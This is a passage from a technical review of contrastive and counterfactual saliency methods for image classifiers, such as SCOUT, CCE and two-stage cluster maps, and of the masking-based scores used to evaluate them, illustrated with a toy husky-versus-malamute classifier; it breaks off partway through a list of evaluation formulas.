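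Using probabilities as the scores avoids these problems. The probabilities of mutually exclusive classes add up to the probability of the group, and evidence that raises all logits equally doesn't change them. In the example with nine rivals, subtracting the rivals' summed probability from the husky probability gives the muzzle a value of almost exactly zero.

It is not clear whether Elisha and colleagues computed their group maps from logits or softmax probabilities. They define $f_c$ as a softmax probability when they introduce their test scores, but their worked example, a Grad-CAM for one class against another, uses logits, and their group formulas use only the term "score". For some methods, they also reused public code for Wang and Wang's technique, which starts after the softmax, as the *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* by Eriksson and colleagues describes. If the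 class-against-group maps started from logits, the weight of -8 applies to them. The test scores for groups, however, do divide by the number of classes.

### Why husky rather than just dog?

This question differs from the earlier ones because its two labels do not exclude each other. A husky is a dog, so the model can't classify an image as "husky" instead of "dog" in the way it can classify one as "husky" instead of "malamute". The probability of "dog" is always at least as high as that of "husky".

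The usual reading is that the person already accepts "dog" and wants to know what narrowed it down, which makes the question "Why husky and not some other dog?". The algebra supports this reading. The probability of a class is the probability of its group times its share of the group, $p_A = P_G\,q_A$. For the toy husky, 0.879 is 0.9975 × 0.881. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\nabla\log p_A = (1-P_G)\big(\nabla z_G - \nabla z_{\text{rest}}\big) + (1-q_A)\big(\nabla z_A - \nabla z_{G\setminus A}\big)$$

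where $z_{G\setminus A}$ is the group logit of the other members. The first bracket answers "Why dog and not anything else?", and the second answers "Why husky and not some other dog?". The map of the husky probability is thus a mixture of the two, and each counts in proportion to the model's remaining doubt about it. In the toy, the mixture is 0.0025 × (6, 0, 0) + 0.119 × (0, 2, 0). The model hardly doubts that the animal is a dog, so the map shows almost nothing but the eyes. Drawing the two brackets as separate maps would let a viewer see both steps.

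One could instead take the question literally and subtract the dog score from the husky score. If the dog score is the group logit, this causes no problem, because $z_A - z_G = \log q_A$, and its gradient is exactly the second term. The map is (0, 0.24, 0), a scaled-down copy of the contrast with the other dogs. If the dog score is the sum of the husky and malamute logits, the husky logit cancels, leaving only the malamute map with its signs reversed, (-4, 0, -1).

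The person may instead be asking why the model gave such a specific answer when it could have answered "dog". An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no "dog" output. A larger collection described by Inria, ImageNet10K, has 10,179 classes that may be leaves or parents in the tree. A classifier trained on it could have outputs for both a category and some of its members, and the difference between the two logits would then answer the question literally. It would show what makes a photograph look like one that people label "husky" rather than "dog", which partly reflects how specific the people were.

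### Comparing a name with a broader name

Models that match images to text, such as CLIP, make these comparisons much easier. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. This similarity serves as the logit, so any phrase can be a class, and CLIP can score "dog" directly, without combining scores for individual breeds.

Zhang and colleagues applied Finer-CAM, which subtracts part of the foil's score, to pairs of phrases. Grad-CAM produced a faint map for "red epaulets", the red shoulder patches of some birds. Finer-CAM located the patches accurately when "bird" was the foil. The phrase "red epaulets" presumably also matches the bird as a whole, and subtracting part of the score for "bird" removes much of that match.

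They then used such maps to check a classifier of bird species. The CUB-200 dataset lists attributes for every species, such as the colour of the crown. For a species and its most similar rival, they picked the three attributes that differ most and drew a map of each with "bird" as the foil. They compared these with the classifier's own contrastive map for the two species. In one example, the classifier relied mainly on the crest, and in another on the blue around the head.

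Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the real differences between the species. Two examples are little evidence for that, and the check is not fully independent, because both sets of maps use CLIP's image encoder and the same saliency method and so could share an error.

The same technique could compare "husky" with "dog" directly. The answer would have a different meaning from the one in the previous section, because a photograph can match the phrase "husky" better than "dog" even though every husky is a dog. The map would then show which regions make the narrower phrase fit better. The published examples don't show how well this works for nested labels, because an epaulet is a part of a bird, not a kind of bird.

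### First the cluster, then the class

Xie and colleagues combine broad and narrow questions in one procedure to explain all of a model's leading labels, not only the first. GoogLeNet labels one of their photographs, of a screwdriver, as screwdriver with a probability of 0.49 and syringe with 0.38. The Grad-CAM maps for the two labels are almost identical. The contrastive maps mark the handle for screwdriver and the shaft for syringe.

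Photographs with several objects need more than this. For a picture of a cello and a guitar, ResNet-50 gives cello 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. Violin is the interesting rival for cello, because both are candidate labels for the same instrument in the picture. But violin has only 14% of the four other labels' combined probability. If all four form one compound foil, the map for cello mostly explains why the label is not a guitar or a banjo, and the cello's location is enough to explain that.

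Xie and colleagues therefore sort the leading labels into clusters that compete for the same object. They first tried to group labels whose ordinary maps overlap, but found no threshold that suited all cases. They now learn the clusters from the model's behaviour:

1. They run the classifier on its training photographs and write down the leading labels for each one. Each list counts as a short document, with the labels as its words.
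2. A method for finding topics in text, hierarchical latent tree analysis, arranges the labels in a tree. Labels that often appear in the same list end up close together, such as hare and wood rabbit.
3. For a new photograph, they take the leading labels, at most five in their experiments, and keep only the part of the tree that contains them. Cutting this part just above the labels yields the clusters.

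In the example, one cluster contains cello and violin, and the other contains acoustic guitar, electric guitar and banjo. The first stage subtracts the map of all the other clusters from the map of one cluster and sets negative values to zero. It places the evidence for the cello and violin on the right of the picture and the evidence for the guitars and banjo on the left.

The second stage does the same kind of subtraction within a cluster and keeps only the area where the first map is positive. The resulting map highlights the bottom of the body for cello against violin, and the middle of the strings for violin against cello. In the other cluster, it highlights the lower body for acoustic guitar, the bridge for banjo and the strings for electric guitar.

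The stages match the two factors of the probability, the group's probability and the class's share of it, except that the method ignores every label outside the short list. They also need different levels of detail. Finding an instrument requires only a coarse map, whereas telling a cello from a violin requires a fine one. Xie and colleagues use these settings:

| Underlying method | Between clusters | Within a cluster |
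|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | Last convolutional block (Conv5_3) | End of the block before it (Conv4_6) |
| Grad-CAM on GoogLeNet | Inception5b | Inception4e |
| *RISE* | 5,000 masks, mask probability 0.3 | 3,000 masks, mask probability 0.15 |

On ResNet-50, the earlier layer has a finer grid, with 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, but Grad-CAM at earlier layers tends to mark other objects as well. Restricting the second map to the area marked in the first prevents it from marking the wrong instrument.

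The restriction can also hide a feature that distinguishes two members of a cluster, because that feature may not be evidence for the cluster itself. In the toy example, if the method treats the dogs and cats as two clusters, the first stage marks only the muzzle, because the Siamese has blue eyes too. The eyes separate husky from malamute in the second stage, but they lie outside the permitted area, so the final map is blank. A blank map is less likely in a real network, where evidence is unlikely to cancel exactly and, on a coarse grid, the first map usually spreads over much of the object.

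Xie and colleagues also subtract finished maps. With Grad-CAM, this subtraction loses evidence against rival classes, as it did for husky and Siamese. The two-stage maps still had better masking scores than one-stage maps in the paper's own evaluation.

### Groups by meaning and groups by confusion

Xie and colleagues group classes by which ones the model confuses, rather than by word meaning as WordNet does, and they report large differences between the two trees. Screwdriver and syringe are far apart in WordNet but close in the tree learned from ResNet-50, since both are long thin objects with a grip. A group of at least five classes would probably also have included both the cello and the guitars, so the first stage could not have distinguished cello from guitar.

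Confusion clusters are useful for explaining mistakes. Xie and colleagues show a padlock with keys for which ResNet-50 spread its probability over its five leading labels, all of them wrong: necklace, whistle, magnetic compass, stopwatch and wall clock. Compass and stopwatch form a cluster, and the evidence for both lies on a ring. The second stage marks where a compass would have a loop for hanging and where a stopwatch would have a button. The five labels don't belong to any everyday category, so a dictionary group probably wouldn't have led to these comparisons.

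But labels also share a cluster when their objects appear in the same photographs, as with mouse and computer keyboard, or drum and drumstick. Xie and colleagues argue that such labels compete for one composite object. That makes sense for a classifier that must choose a single label, but the second stage then only shows where the mouse and the keyboard are, which the first stage is meant to do.

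One of their own examples goes further wrong. For a photograph with the labels hoopskirt, gown, groom and lakeside, the method puts gown together with groom and leaves hoopskirt by itself. Hoopskirt and gown are the two labels that could name the same dress, and the maps never contrast them with each other.

Confusion clusters are also specific to one model. Another network may confuse different labels, which would change the foil in "Why cello and not the rest of its cluster?" WordNet groups are the same for every network, so they suit comparisons between models, and most have names that a user would recognise. For "Why dog?" a WordNet group is the obvious choice, because the user has already named the category. When the user has only a list of uncertain labels, confusion clusters are more likely to suggest a useful foil.

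## What changes when the contrast is found by altering the image?

The methods described so far leave the photograph unchanged and change which score is explained. Other methods alter the photograph, or the network's internal representation of it, until the model's output moves towards the foil, and derive the explanation from that alteration. They start from the counterfactual question of what would have to change for the model to predict "malamute", whereas the contrastive question is which evidence in this photograph favours husky over malamute.

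Many papers treat contrastive and counterfactual questions as the same. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) uses the two terms as synonyms, which causes no problem in its example. A picture shows a truck and not a car because it has a flatbed, and without the flatbed it would be a car. The flatbed answers both questions because it belongs to the truck and is in the picture. The questions have different answers when the distinguishing feature belongs to the foil and is missing from the picture.

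Suppose the toy classifier also detects a tail curled over the back, with a weight of 3 for malamute and 0 for the other classes. The husky photograph stops at the shoulders, so the tail's activation is 0 and the logits don't change.

| | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears | Curled tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the photograph | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrastive map, husky against malamute | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
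| Smallest change that makes the two equally likely | 0 | -0.31 | 0 | +0.46 |

The contrastive map gives feature $j$ the value $(w^c_j - w^d_j)\,a_j$. The smallest change that brings the two classes level, measured by Euclidean distance, is

$$\delta_j = -\frac{(z_c - z_d)\,(w^c_j - w^d_j)}{\sum_k (w^c_k - w^d_k)^2}$$

The activation $a_j$ appears only in the first expression. The tail, which is absent from the photograph, therefore scores zero in the contrastive map but is the largest change in the counterfactual answer. Removing the blue eyes would only produce a tie, whereas adding a tail with an activation of 1 would make malamute win by 8 to 7. No region of the photograph can show this, and a masking test can't reveal it because it can only hide what is already there.

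### Pertinent negatives

An absent stroke on a handwritten digit has a location, because it would fill pixels that are now black. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) search for such pixels. They call these pixels "pertinent negatives", a term from medicine and criminology. A doctor, for example, may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia partly because the patient has no sputum or chills. For one handwritten 3, the method marks a missing horizontal line, short and at the top, that would turn the 3 into a 5.

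With $s_i$ for the model's score for class $i$ and $A$ for the predicted class, the search looks for the addition $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\,\max\Big\{s_A(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq A}s_i(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term rewards an addition that lets another class overtake $A$, up to a lead of $\kappa$. The next two keep the addition small and limit it to few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the last term favours results that look like real digits. The search may only brighten pixels, so it can add strokes but not erase them. A second search finds the pertinent positives, a minimal part of the digit that the classifier gives the same label when it is shown alone.

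A pertinent negative is something absent from the image whose absence supports the predicted class, whereas a negative region on a saliency map is present in the image and counts against that class. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation.

The method's search also determines the foil, which is whichever class is easiest to reach. The method needs a pixel value to represent absence, such as black for digits. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the most common pixel value, but in a picture of a husky on snow, that would make the white fur on its face count as absent. Their only experiments on pictures of objects or symbols use digits. They report that the additions changed the label every time, but the method guarantees this whenever it returns a result,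 because it keeps only additions that change the label.

### Borrowing the missing part from a second photograph

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take the missing evidence from a real photograph of the foil. They call this photograph the distractor. They split the network after its last convolutional layer, which represents a bird photograph as a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Their search tries copying each cell of the distractor's grid over each cell of the original's, 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs in all, and computes the foil's probability with the rest of the network each time. It keeps the swap that gives the highest probability and repeats until the label changes. With VGG-16 on the CUB bird photographs, this took 7.4 swaps on average for a random foil and 5.3 for a species with similar attributes.

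The result is a pair of marked regions, one in each photograph, which can show evidence missing from the photograph being classified. In one example, the model mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red spot on its wing was hardly visible. The search copied the red spot from another photograph of the correct species. A contrastive map of the misclassified photograph alone could not have shown a clear red spot.

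The explanation depends partly on the distractor photograph. The most important cell in the original image was the same 78% of the time across different distractors of the same species, but only 42% of the time across different foil species, so the choice of foil species matters more than the choice of photograph.

A swap can also change the score without making sense. The two regions contained the same body part only 20% of the time, and in one of the paper's failures, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. No such bird appeared in the training images, so the network's response may reveal little about real birds. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore require both regions to show the same part. They report explanations that are 27% more semantically consistent and an order of magnitude faster to compute.

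### SCOUT: three maps multiplied together

Wang and Vasconcelos avoid the search altogether. With $M^A$ and $M^B$ for the maps of the predicted class and the foil, and $M^s$ for a map of the model's confidence, SCOUT computes at every position

$$D = M^A \cdot \big(\max M^B - M^B\big)\cdot M^s$$

The middle factor is large where the foil has little support. In the toy example, the muzzle, eyes and ears have values of (4, 2, 1) in the husky map and (4, 0, 1) in the malamute map, so the product of the first two factors is (0, 8, 3). The ears remain because a product, unlike a difference, does not cancel shared evidence, so the confidence map has to remove them. If confidence is the highest class probability, its map is about (0.01, 0.21, 0), and only the eyes remain in the full product.

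That confidence score is the highest probability, which is the predicted class's own. Wang and Vasconcelos also define the class maps from probabilities, so if both maps come from the same layer, the formula multiplies the husky map by itself. That map already contrasts husky with all the other classes, as the softmax gradient shows. Wang and Vasconcelos got their best results with a different score, from a separate network that predicts how difficult an image is.

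SCOUT shows the foil's features by swapping the two classes and repeating the calculation on a photograph of the foil. For a Laysan and a sooty albatross, it marks the throat and bill in both pictures. SCOUT does not test whether swapping those regions would change the label, so its two explanations are contrastive rather than counterfactual, despite its name.

When the foil was random, the marked regions on VGG-16 contained a distinguishing body part with a precision of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for region swapping. When the foil was a similar species, the figures were 0.64 and 0.56. Wang and Vasconcelos derived the correct answers from lists of bird attributes, so a map scores well if it shows how the species differ, even if the model relies on something else.

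### The perturbation in counterfactual contrastive explanation

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (2023), combine an altered image with maps in the style of Grad-CAM and need no second photograph. They call the method counterfactual contrastive explanation, or CCE. For "Why P rather than Q?", it first looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$z_P(x')^2 - z_Q(x')^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_{\text{other}}(x),\,z_{\text{other}}(x')\big) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

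The first two terms are meant to lower the logit of P and raise that of Q. The third is the mean squared change in all the other logits, which discourages changes to unrelated classes. The method follows the gradient in small steps and pulls the image back whenever it moves further than $\varepsilon$ from the original. For plain "Why P?", it drops the term for Q.

Squaring the logits doesn't quite have the effect Wang and colleagues describe. Minimising $z_P^2$ drives the logit towards zero rather than as low as possible. If the foil's logit starts below zero, as tabby's does in the toy classifier, maximising its square pushes it further down, which moves the image away from the foil.

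They set $\varepsilon$ to 2 for images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, this is a change of about 0.005 per value, or 1.3 of 255 brightness levels, which is too small to see.

### From the perturbation to two maps

Because the change is invisible, CCE compares what the network makes of the two images. It computes a Grad-CAM map $R_t$ without the final ReLU for both, where $t$ is the class under explanation, and separates the increases from the decreases:

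$$M_{\text{pro}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(R_t(x'_n) - \bar R_t(x)\big) \qquad\qquad M_{\text{sup}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\bar R_t(x) - R_t(x'_n)\big)$$

The $x'_n$ are five altered images from different starting points, and $\bar R_t(x)$ is the average of the maps for five copies of the original image with random noise added. The method then rescales each map to the range 0 to 1. For "Why P?", $t$ is P, and the suppressed features $M_{\text{sup}}$ form the positive map. For "Why P rather than Q?", $t$ is Q. The suppressed features again form the positive map, and the promoted features $M_{\text{pro}}$ form the negative map, which shows the evidence for Q.

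Wang and colleagues define the score behind $R_t$ as a probability, and the toy classifier shows why this matters. The table gives the map of the malamute probability for the original and two altered versions. The first version has the smallest change that makes the two breeds equally likely. The second removes the blue eyes and adds a tail with an activation of 2.3.

| Map of the malamute probability | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears | Curled tail |
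|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (12% malamute) | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered to a tie (50%) | 0.00 | -0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Altered further (99.9%) | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

At the tie, CCE gives the right answer. The tail appears on the negative map because its value has risen, and the eyes appear on the positive map because theirs has fallen. In the last row, the value for the eyes has risen from -0.21 to 0, so they dominate the negative map, as if blue eyes were evidence for a malamute, and the positive map is blank. The result depends on how far the alteration goes because the gradient of a probability fades as the model becomes certain. CCE limits the size of the alteration but not the final probability. Using the logit would not help here, since blue eyes have no weight for malamute and the positive map would be blank in both cases.

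The noise, which is added only to the original, is another possible source of error. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per value, it moves the original by a distance of about 19, nearly ten times the limit on the alteration. Random noise disturbs a network much less than a targeted change of the same size, but it may still cause some of the difference between the maps.

The published examples also raise doubts, because a contrastive map should leave out what both classes share. For "Why impala, rather than hartebeest?", the positive map marks the horns, although Wang and colleagues describe the two animals' horns as similar. For flamingo and spoonbill, they write that the positive map emphasises the similarity of the bodies.

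### Why is this one P while that one is Q?

This question compares two images. CCE splits it into "Why is the first image P rather than Q?" and "Why is the second image Q rather than P?", and produces a separate pair of maps for each.

The paper's example uses a photograph of an ostrich and the same photograph after an adversarial attack, an invisible change designed to make the model classify it as a bustard. Grad-CAM marks the body in both. For the original, CCE puts the neck on the negative map and the thighs on the positive one. For the attacked image, it marks the head and body as crucial for the bustard classification.

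The two pairs of maps differ, but the viewer has to work out how the difference explains the two labels. Miller warns of a similar problem with placing two explanations side by side. Because neither half of the calculation uses the other image, the method could miss a difference in lighting or pose that decided the labels of an ordinary pair, such as a husky and a similar malamute.

### What the main numbers test

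Wang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and the validation sets of PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2017, with VGG-19 and ResNet-50 as classifiers. For their main comparison, they ran insertion and deletion on the 1,000 photographs, using blurring instead of blank pixels. The last two columns show the insertion score minus the deletion score. CALM and I-GOS are pointwise methods.

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Difference, ResNet-50 | Difference, VGG-19 |
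|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCE, mixed map | 58.02 | 17.96 | 40.06 | 40.99 |
| CCE, positive map | 57.47 | 18.14 | 39.33 | 40.07 |
| CALM | 54.18 | 14.23 | 39.95 | 39.91 |
| I-GOS | 56.46 | 16.75 | 39.71 | 40.71 |
| Prabhushankar and colleagues | 57.18 | 17.92 | 39.26 | 35.82 |
| SCOUT | 53.78 | 14.87 | 38.91 | 39.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.43 | 18.87 | 37.56 | 30.21 |

CCE leads on both networks, but only by 0.11 and 0.28 points, and only with the mixed map, which is 70% suppressed and 30% promoted features. The positive map alone falls behind I-GOS on both. More importantly, the mixed map answers "Why P?". The comparison contains no test of whether the maps for "Why P rather than Q?" separate the two classes. (CCE also leads on a score of the paper's own that rates the alteration and not the map.)

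### Changes that flip the label without meaning anything

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) object in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* that CCE's explanations are unconvincing because it changes the prediction through an imperceptible alteration. If such an alteration really does change the model's prediction from flamingo to spoonbill, the explanation is true of the model, but users want to know about visible features such as heads and beaks. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that not every internal difference after an edit matters to the model's behaviour, so a map of these differences may mark irrelevant regions.

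Zhang, Yin and Lee also swap features. They find the cell in a misclassified photograph's feature grid that most supports the wrong label, replace it with a similar cell from one of 20 correctly classified photographs, and repeat until the model gives the right label. As in CCE, one map then shows the increases between the first and last grids, and another shows the decreases. On CUB with ResNet-50, they report an insertion score of 43.02 and a deletion score of 10.27, compared with 40.47 and 11.14 for CCE. Another table in the paper gives the deletion score as 9.27.

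A more serious problem with the comparison is that six of the older methods, including *RISE*, Score-CAM and that of Prabhushankar and colleagues, have insertion scores on CUB exactly 20.00 points below those that Wang and colleagues published for ImageNet-style photographs. The two sets of deletion scores are identical to two decimals. Independent measurements on different photographs are unlikely to match this way. Until someone explains the match, the table is weak evidence for the new method.

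### Realistic edits with diffusion models

A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, can produce edits that a person can see and recognise, but meaningless changes remain a problem. *DocVCE* (2025) describes two earlier attempts to filter them out. One corrects the classifier's gradients with those of a second classifier that resists adversarial attacks, so the edit partly reflects the second classifier. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, criticise relying on outside classifiers that must work on noisy images. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, add that outside encoders and generators do not account for the decision boundaries of the classifier being explained.

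These methods usually produce an edited picture, not a saliency map. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, using a saliency map to choose the region to edit. Subtracting the edited picture from the original gives a map, but *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that this map shows what changed, including any artefacts of the generator, and not which changes influenced the prediction.

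The same paper instead uses the edited picture as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. In the toy classifier, this solves the problem of the missing tail. When the baseline is the tied version and the score being explained is the difference between the husky and malamute logits, the blue eyes receive 0.62 and the missing tail 1.38, which add up to the whole gap of 2. On a real photograph, the tail's value would fall on the pixels where the edit drew a tail, so the user would also need to see the edited picture.

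### The cost in time

Subtracting two logits before the backward pass takes about 50 milliseconds, according to Piland and colleagues. Dhurandhar and colleagues run nine searches of 1,000 steps for each pertinent negative. The published times for the other methods, in seconds per image, disagree widely:

| Method | In its own paper | In later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Region swapping | 1.3 to 1.9 | About 50 on VGG-16 and 0.9 on ResNet-50 (Wang and Vasconcelos); 6.7 (Zhang, Yin and Lee) |
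| SCOUT | 0.04 on VGG-16, 0.01 on ResNet-50 | 16.2 (Wang and colleagues) |
| CCE | 4.2 | 13.5 (Zhang, Yin and Lee) |

Part of the spread in running times comes from grid size. Wang and Vasconcelos ran region swapping on a 14 by 14 VGG-16 grid, which has 16 times as many pairs to try as the 7 by 7 grid of Goyal and colleagues. SCOUT needs only a few backward passes, and nothing comparable explains why it takes 16 seconds, so that figure probably reflects the implementation.

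## How are such maps tested, and which methods answer which question best?

Ordinary deletion gives the toy husky's muzzle and eyes similar scores, because removing the muzzle lowers the husky probability only slightly more than removing the eyes does. But removing the eyes leaves the probability of dog close to 1, and the model can no longer distinguish the breeds. Removing the muzzle lowers the probability of dog from 0.998 to 0.5, though husky remains much more probable than malamute.

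A map for "Why husky and not malamute?" should therefore rank the eyes first, and a map for "Why dog?" should rank the muzzle first. A test that measures only the husky probability gives a higher score to the map that ranks the muzzle first in both cases, so it penalizes the correct contrastive map. The correct group map scores well only by luck, because the test doesn't measure the probabilities of the other dogs. A fair test has to record the foil's probability for a contrastive question and every member's probability for a group question. The relative drop of Zhang and colleagues does this for a single foil, and several other scores have the same purpose.

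### CAUC and CDROP

Two of these scores come from Xie and colleagues, who needed them to test their two-stage maps. They reason that if a map has found the evidence for class $c$ over its foil, deleting that evidence should lower the probability of $c$ and raise that of the foil. They combine the two in a product:

$$s_r = p_c\,(1-p_F)$$

Both probabilities are for the image with the $r-1$ highest-ranked pixels deleted. The foil $F$ can be one class or several; if there are several, $p_F$ is the sum of their probabilities. In the toy classifier, with malamute as the foil, the product starts at 0.77. It falls to 0.41 without the muzzle and to 0.25 without the eyes, so it correctly ranks the eyes above the muzzle.

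CAUC, short for contrastive area under the curve, adds up these products. CDROP, the weighted drop in contrastive score, compares only the start with the end:

$$\mathrm{CAUC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{m}s_r \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CDROP}=\frac{s_1-s_{m+1}}{\log_2\!\big(1+\max(m,\tau)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels in the picture and $m$ is the number of salient pixels, those with at least half of the map's highest value. A low CAUC and a high CDROP are good. The denominator of CDROP is 1 when salient pixels make up at most $\tau$ = 5% of the picture, and grows slowly above that. Xie and colleagues justify this penalty by the Weber-Fechner law, which holds that sensation grows with the logarithm of a stimulus, and by the idea that too many bright pixels distract a viewer.

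The penalty can decide the result. In their photograph of a cello and a guitar, the question is why the model prefers cello to violin:

| Map for cello | Salient pixels | CAUC | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Grad-CAM | 12,402 | 0.033 | 0.309 |
| Contrast with all other leading labels | 7,686 | 0.033 | 0.364 |
| Two-stage contrast | 2,377 | 0.023 | 0.505 |

For a picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the penalty divides the plain map's drop by about 2.6 and leaves the two-stage map's drop unchanged. Before the division, the plain map's drop is 0.79, the largest of the three. It removes nearly all of the cello evidence, but it needs a quarter of the picture to do so. Whether that makes it a worse explanation depends on how much one values compactness, which is separate from faithfulness.

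CAUC has no such penalty, but it adds up only the salient pixels, so a map with few of them automatically gets a low sum. Xie and colleagues therefore cut all the maps in a comparison to the smallest number of salient pixels among them, so a map's score depends on which other maps are in the comparison. Their two-stage map with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 has a CAUC of 0.00578 in one comparison and 0.00311 in another. CAUC values from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same set of methods.

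### How the two-stage maps scored

Xie and colleagues applied both scores to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with each leading label as the class and the rest of its confusion cluster as the foil. These are the averages for ResNet-50, with CAUC in thousandths and CDROP in hundredths:

| Map | CAUC, Grad-CAM | CAUC, *RISE* | CDROP, Grad-CAM | CDROP, *RISE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.54 | 5.18 | 6.84 | 8.19 |
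| One stage, subtracting maps | 7.19 | 4.65 | 7.01 | 8.35 |
| One stage, multiplying maps as in *SCOUT* | 7.68 | 4.96 | 5.22 | 7.01 |
| Two stages | 5.78 | 4.08 | 8.21 | 8.97 |

The two-stage maps are best in every column, and GoogLeNet gives the same picture. Subtracting the maps of all the other leading labels in one stage brings only a small improvement over the plain map. Multiplying maps does worse than no contrast at all on CDROP, with both underlying methods and on both networks. (One sentence in the paper puts multiplication ahead of subtraction, but its tables and the rest of its text have them the other way round.)

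The comparison favours the two-stage method because the test measures the contrast within a cluster, which is what the second stage explains. The one-stage maps explain a broader contrast, such as the cello against the guitars and the banjo as well as the violin, but the test scores the cello's map only on the contrast with the violin. The results support the conclusion that a map scores better when it uses the same foil as the test, but they don't show that confusion clusters are the right choice of foil. The second stage also takes its Grad-CAM maps from a layer with a finer grid, which may account for part of the gain.

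A further comparison applies the two-stage procedure to different saliency methods. On ResNet-50, *RISE* had the highest CDROP at 8.97, followed by Grad-CAM at 8.01 and excitation backpropagation at 7.37. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of the picture, reached only 4.89. Without the size penalty, excitation backpropagation would probably have come out ahead. It marks 4,194 salient pixels on average, compared with 1,282 for *RISE*, and a map of that size has its drop divided by about 1.4. On CAUC, *RISE*, Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation score almost the same, between 3.07 and 3.12.

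### CDS rates an altered image

The class deviation score, or CDS, comes from Wang and colleagues, whose method first alters the image and then compares the maps before and after. With $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one and $P$ for the class in question,

$$\mathrm{CDS}=\frac{z_P(x)-z_P(x')}{1+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(z_{\text{other}}(x),\,z_{\text{other}}(x')\big)\big]}$$

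The numerator is how far the score of $P$ falls. The denominator uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the denominator grows when the model's output for the other classes shifts. A good alteration lowers the score of $P$ without changing the output for the other classes.

On ResNet-50 with ImageNet-style photographs, Wang and colleagues' alterations scored 5.96 on CDS. The next best method, which searches for the most damaging mask of a fixed size, scored 4.43, random noise 1.14 and a standard adversarial attack 0.67. This order is unsurprising because, for "Why P?", Wang and colleagues' search minimises the squared logit of P and penalises changes in all the other logits, which is nearly what CDS measures.

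CDS does not specify a foil, so it is contrastive only in that it comes from a paper on contrastive explanation. It can even work against a contrast such as husky versus malamute. If an alteration moves the model from husky towards malamute, malamute also gains relative to tabby and Siamese, and CDS penalizes that gain through its denominator.

### Objections to the earlier scores

Elisha and colleagues criticise all three scores. They correctly say that CDS does not take any particular alternative into account. They also describe it as a measure of what happens after masking, but Wang and colleagues apply it to images altered by noise or an adversarial attack too.

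They object that CAUC's threshold assumes a map with many pixels at zero. Maps from transformers are often nonzero almost everywhere, so the threshold may select very different shares of two maps. This concern is reasonable, and CAUC's dependence on its competitors makes it worse. But the paper reports CAUC and CDROP only for convolutional networks, so it doesn't test the objection on transformers, where it should matter most.

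They also object to multiplying probabilities, arguing that the product penalises maps whose foil starts with a low probability and gives "misleadingly low CAUC values for otherwise informative explanations". That can't be right as worded, since a low CAUC is a good result. If the foil's probability stays near zero, the product does reduce to the probability of the main class, which makes the test ordinary deletion, but so does the difference $p_c - p_F$ that they prefer.

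A better argument for the difference is that it still shows whether the lost probability went to the foil or somewhere else after the main class has collapsed, while the product hardly does. Suppose the husky probability is down to 0.05. If the malamute probability then rises from 0 to 0.9, the product falls only from 0.05 to 0.005, while the difference falls from 0.05 to -0.85.

### Four scores for four questions

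Elisha and colleagues propose one new score for each contrastive or group question in their scheme. All four use the same masking procedure. A map ranks the pixels, the test sets the top 10% to black, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. Write $f_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$ on the original picture, $x_\alpha$ for the picture with a share $\alpha$ of its pixels masked, $A$ and $B$ for two classes and $G$ and $H$ for two groups with $|G|$ and $|H|$ members. At each masking step, the four scores measure:

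$$\mathrm{CCS}:\; f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)$$

$$\mathrm{CGC}:\; \frac12\Big(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}\big(f_k(x_\alpha)-f_k(x)\big)+f_A(x)-f_A(x_\alpha)\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{PGS}:\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)$$

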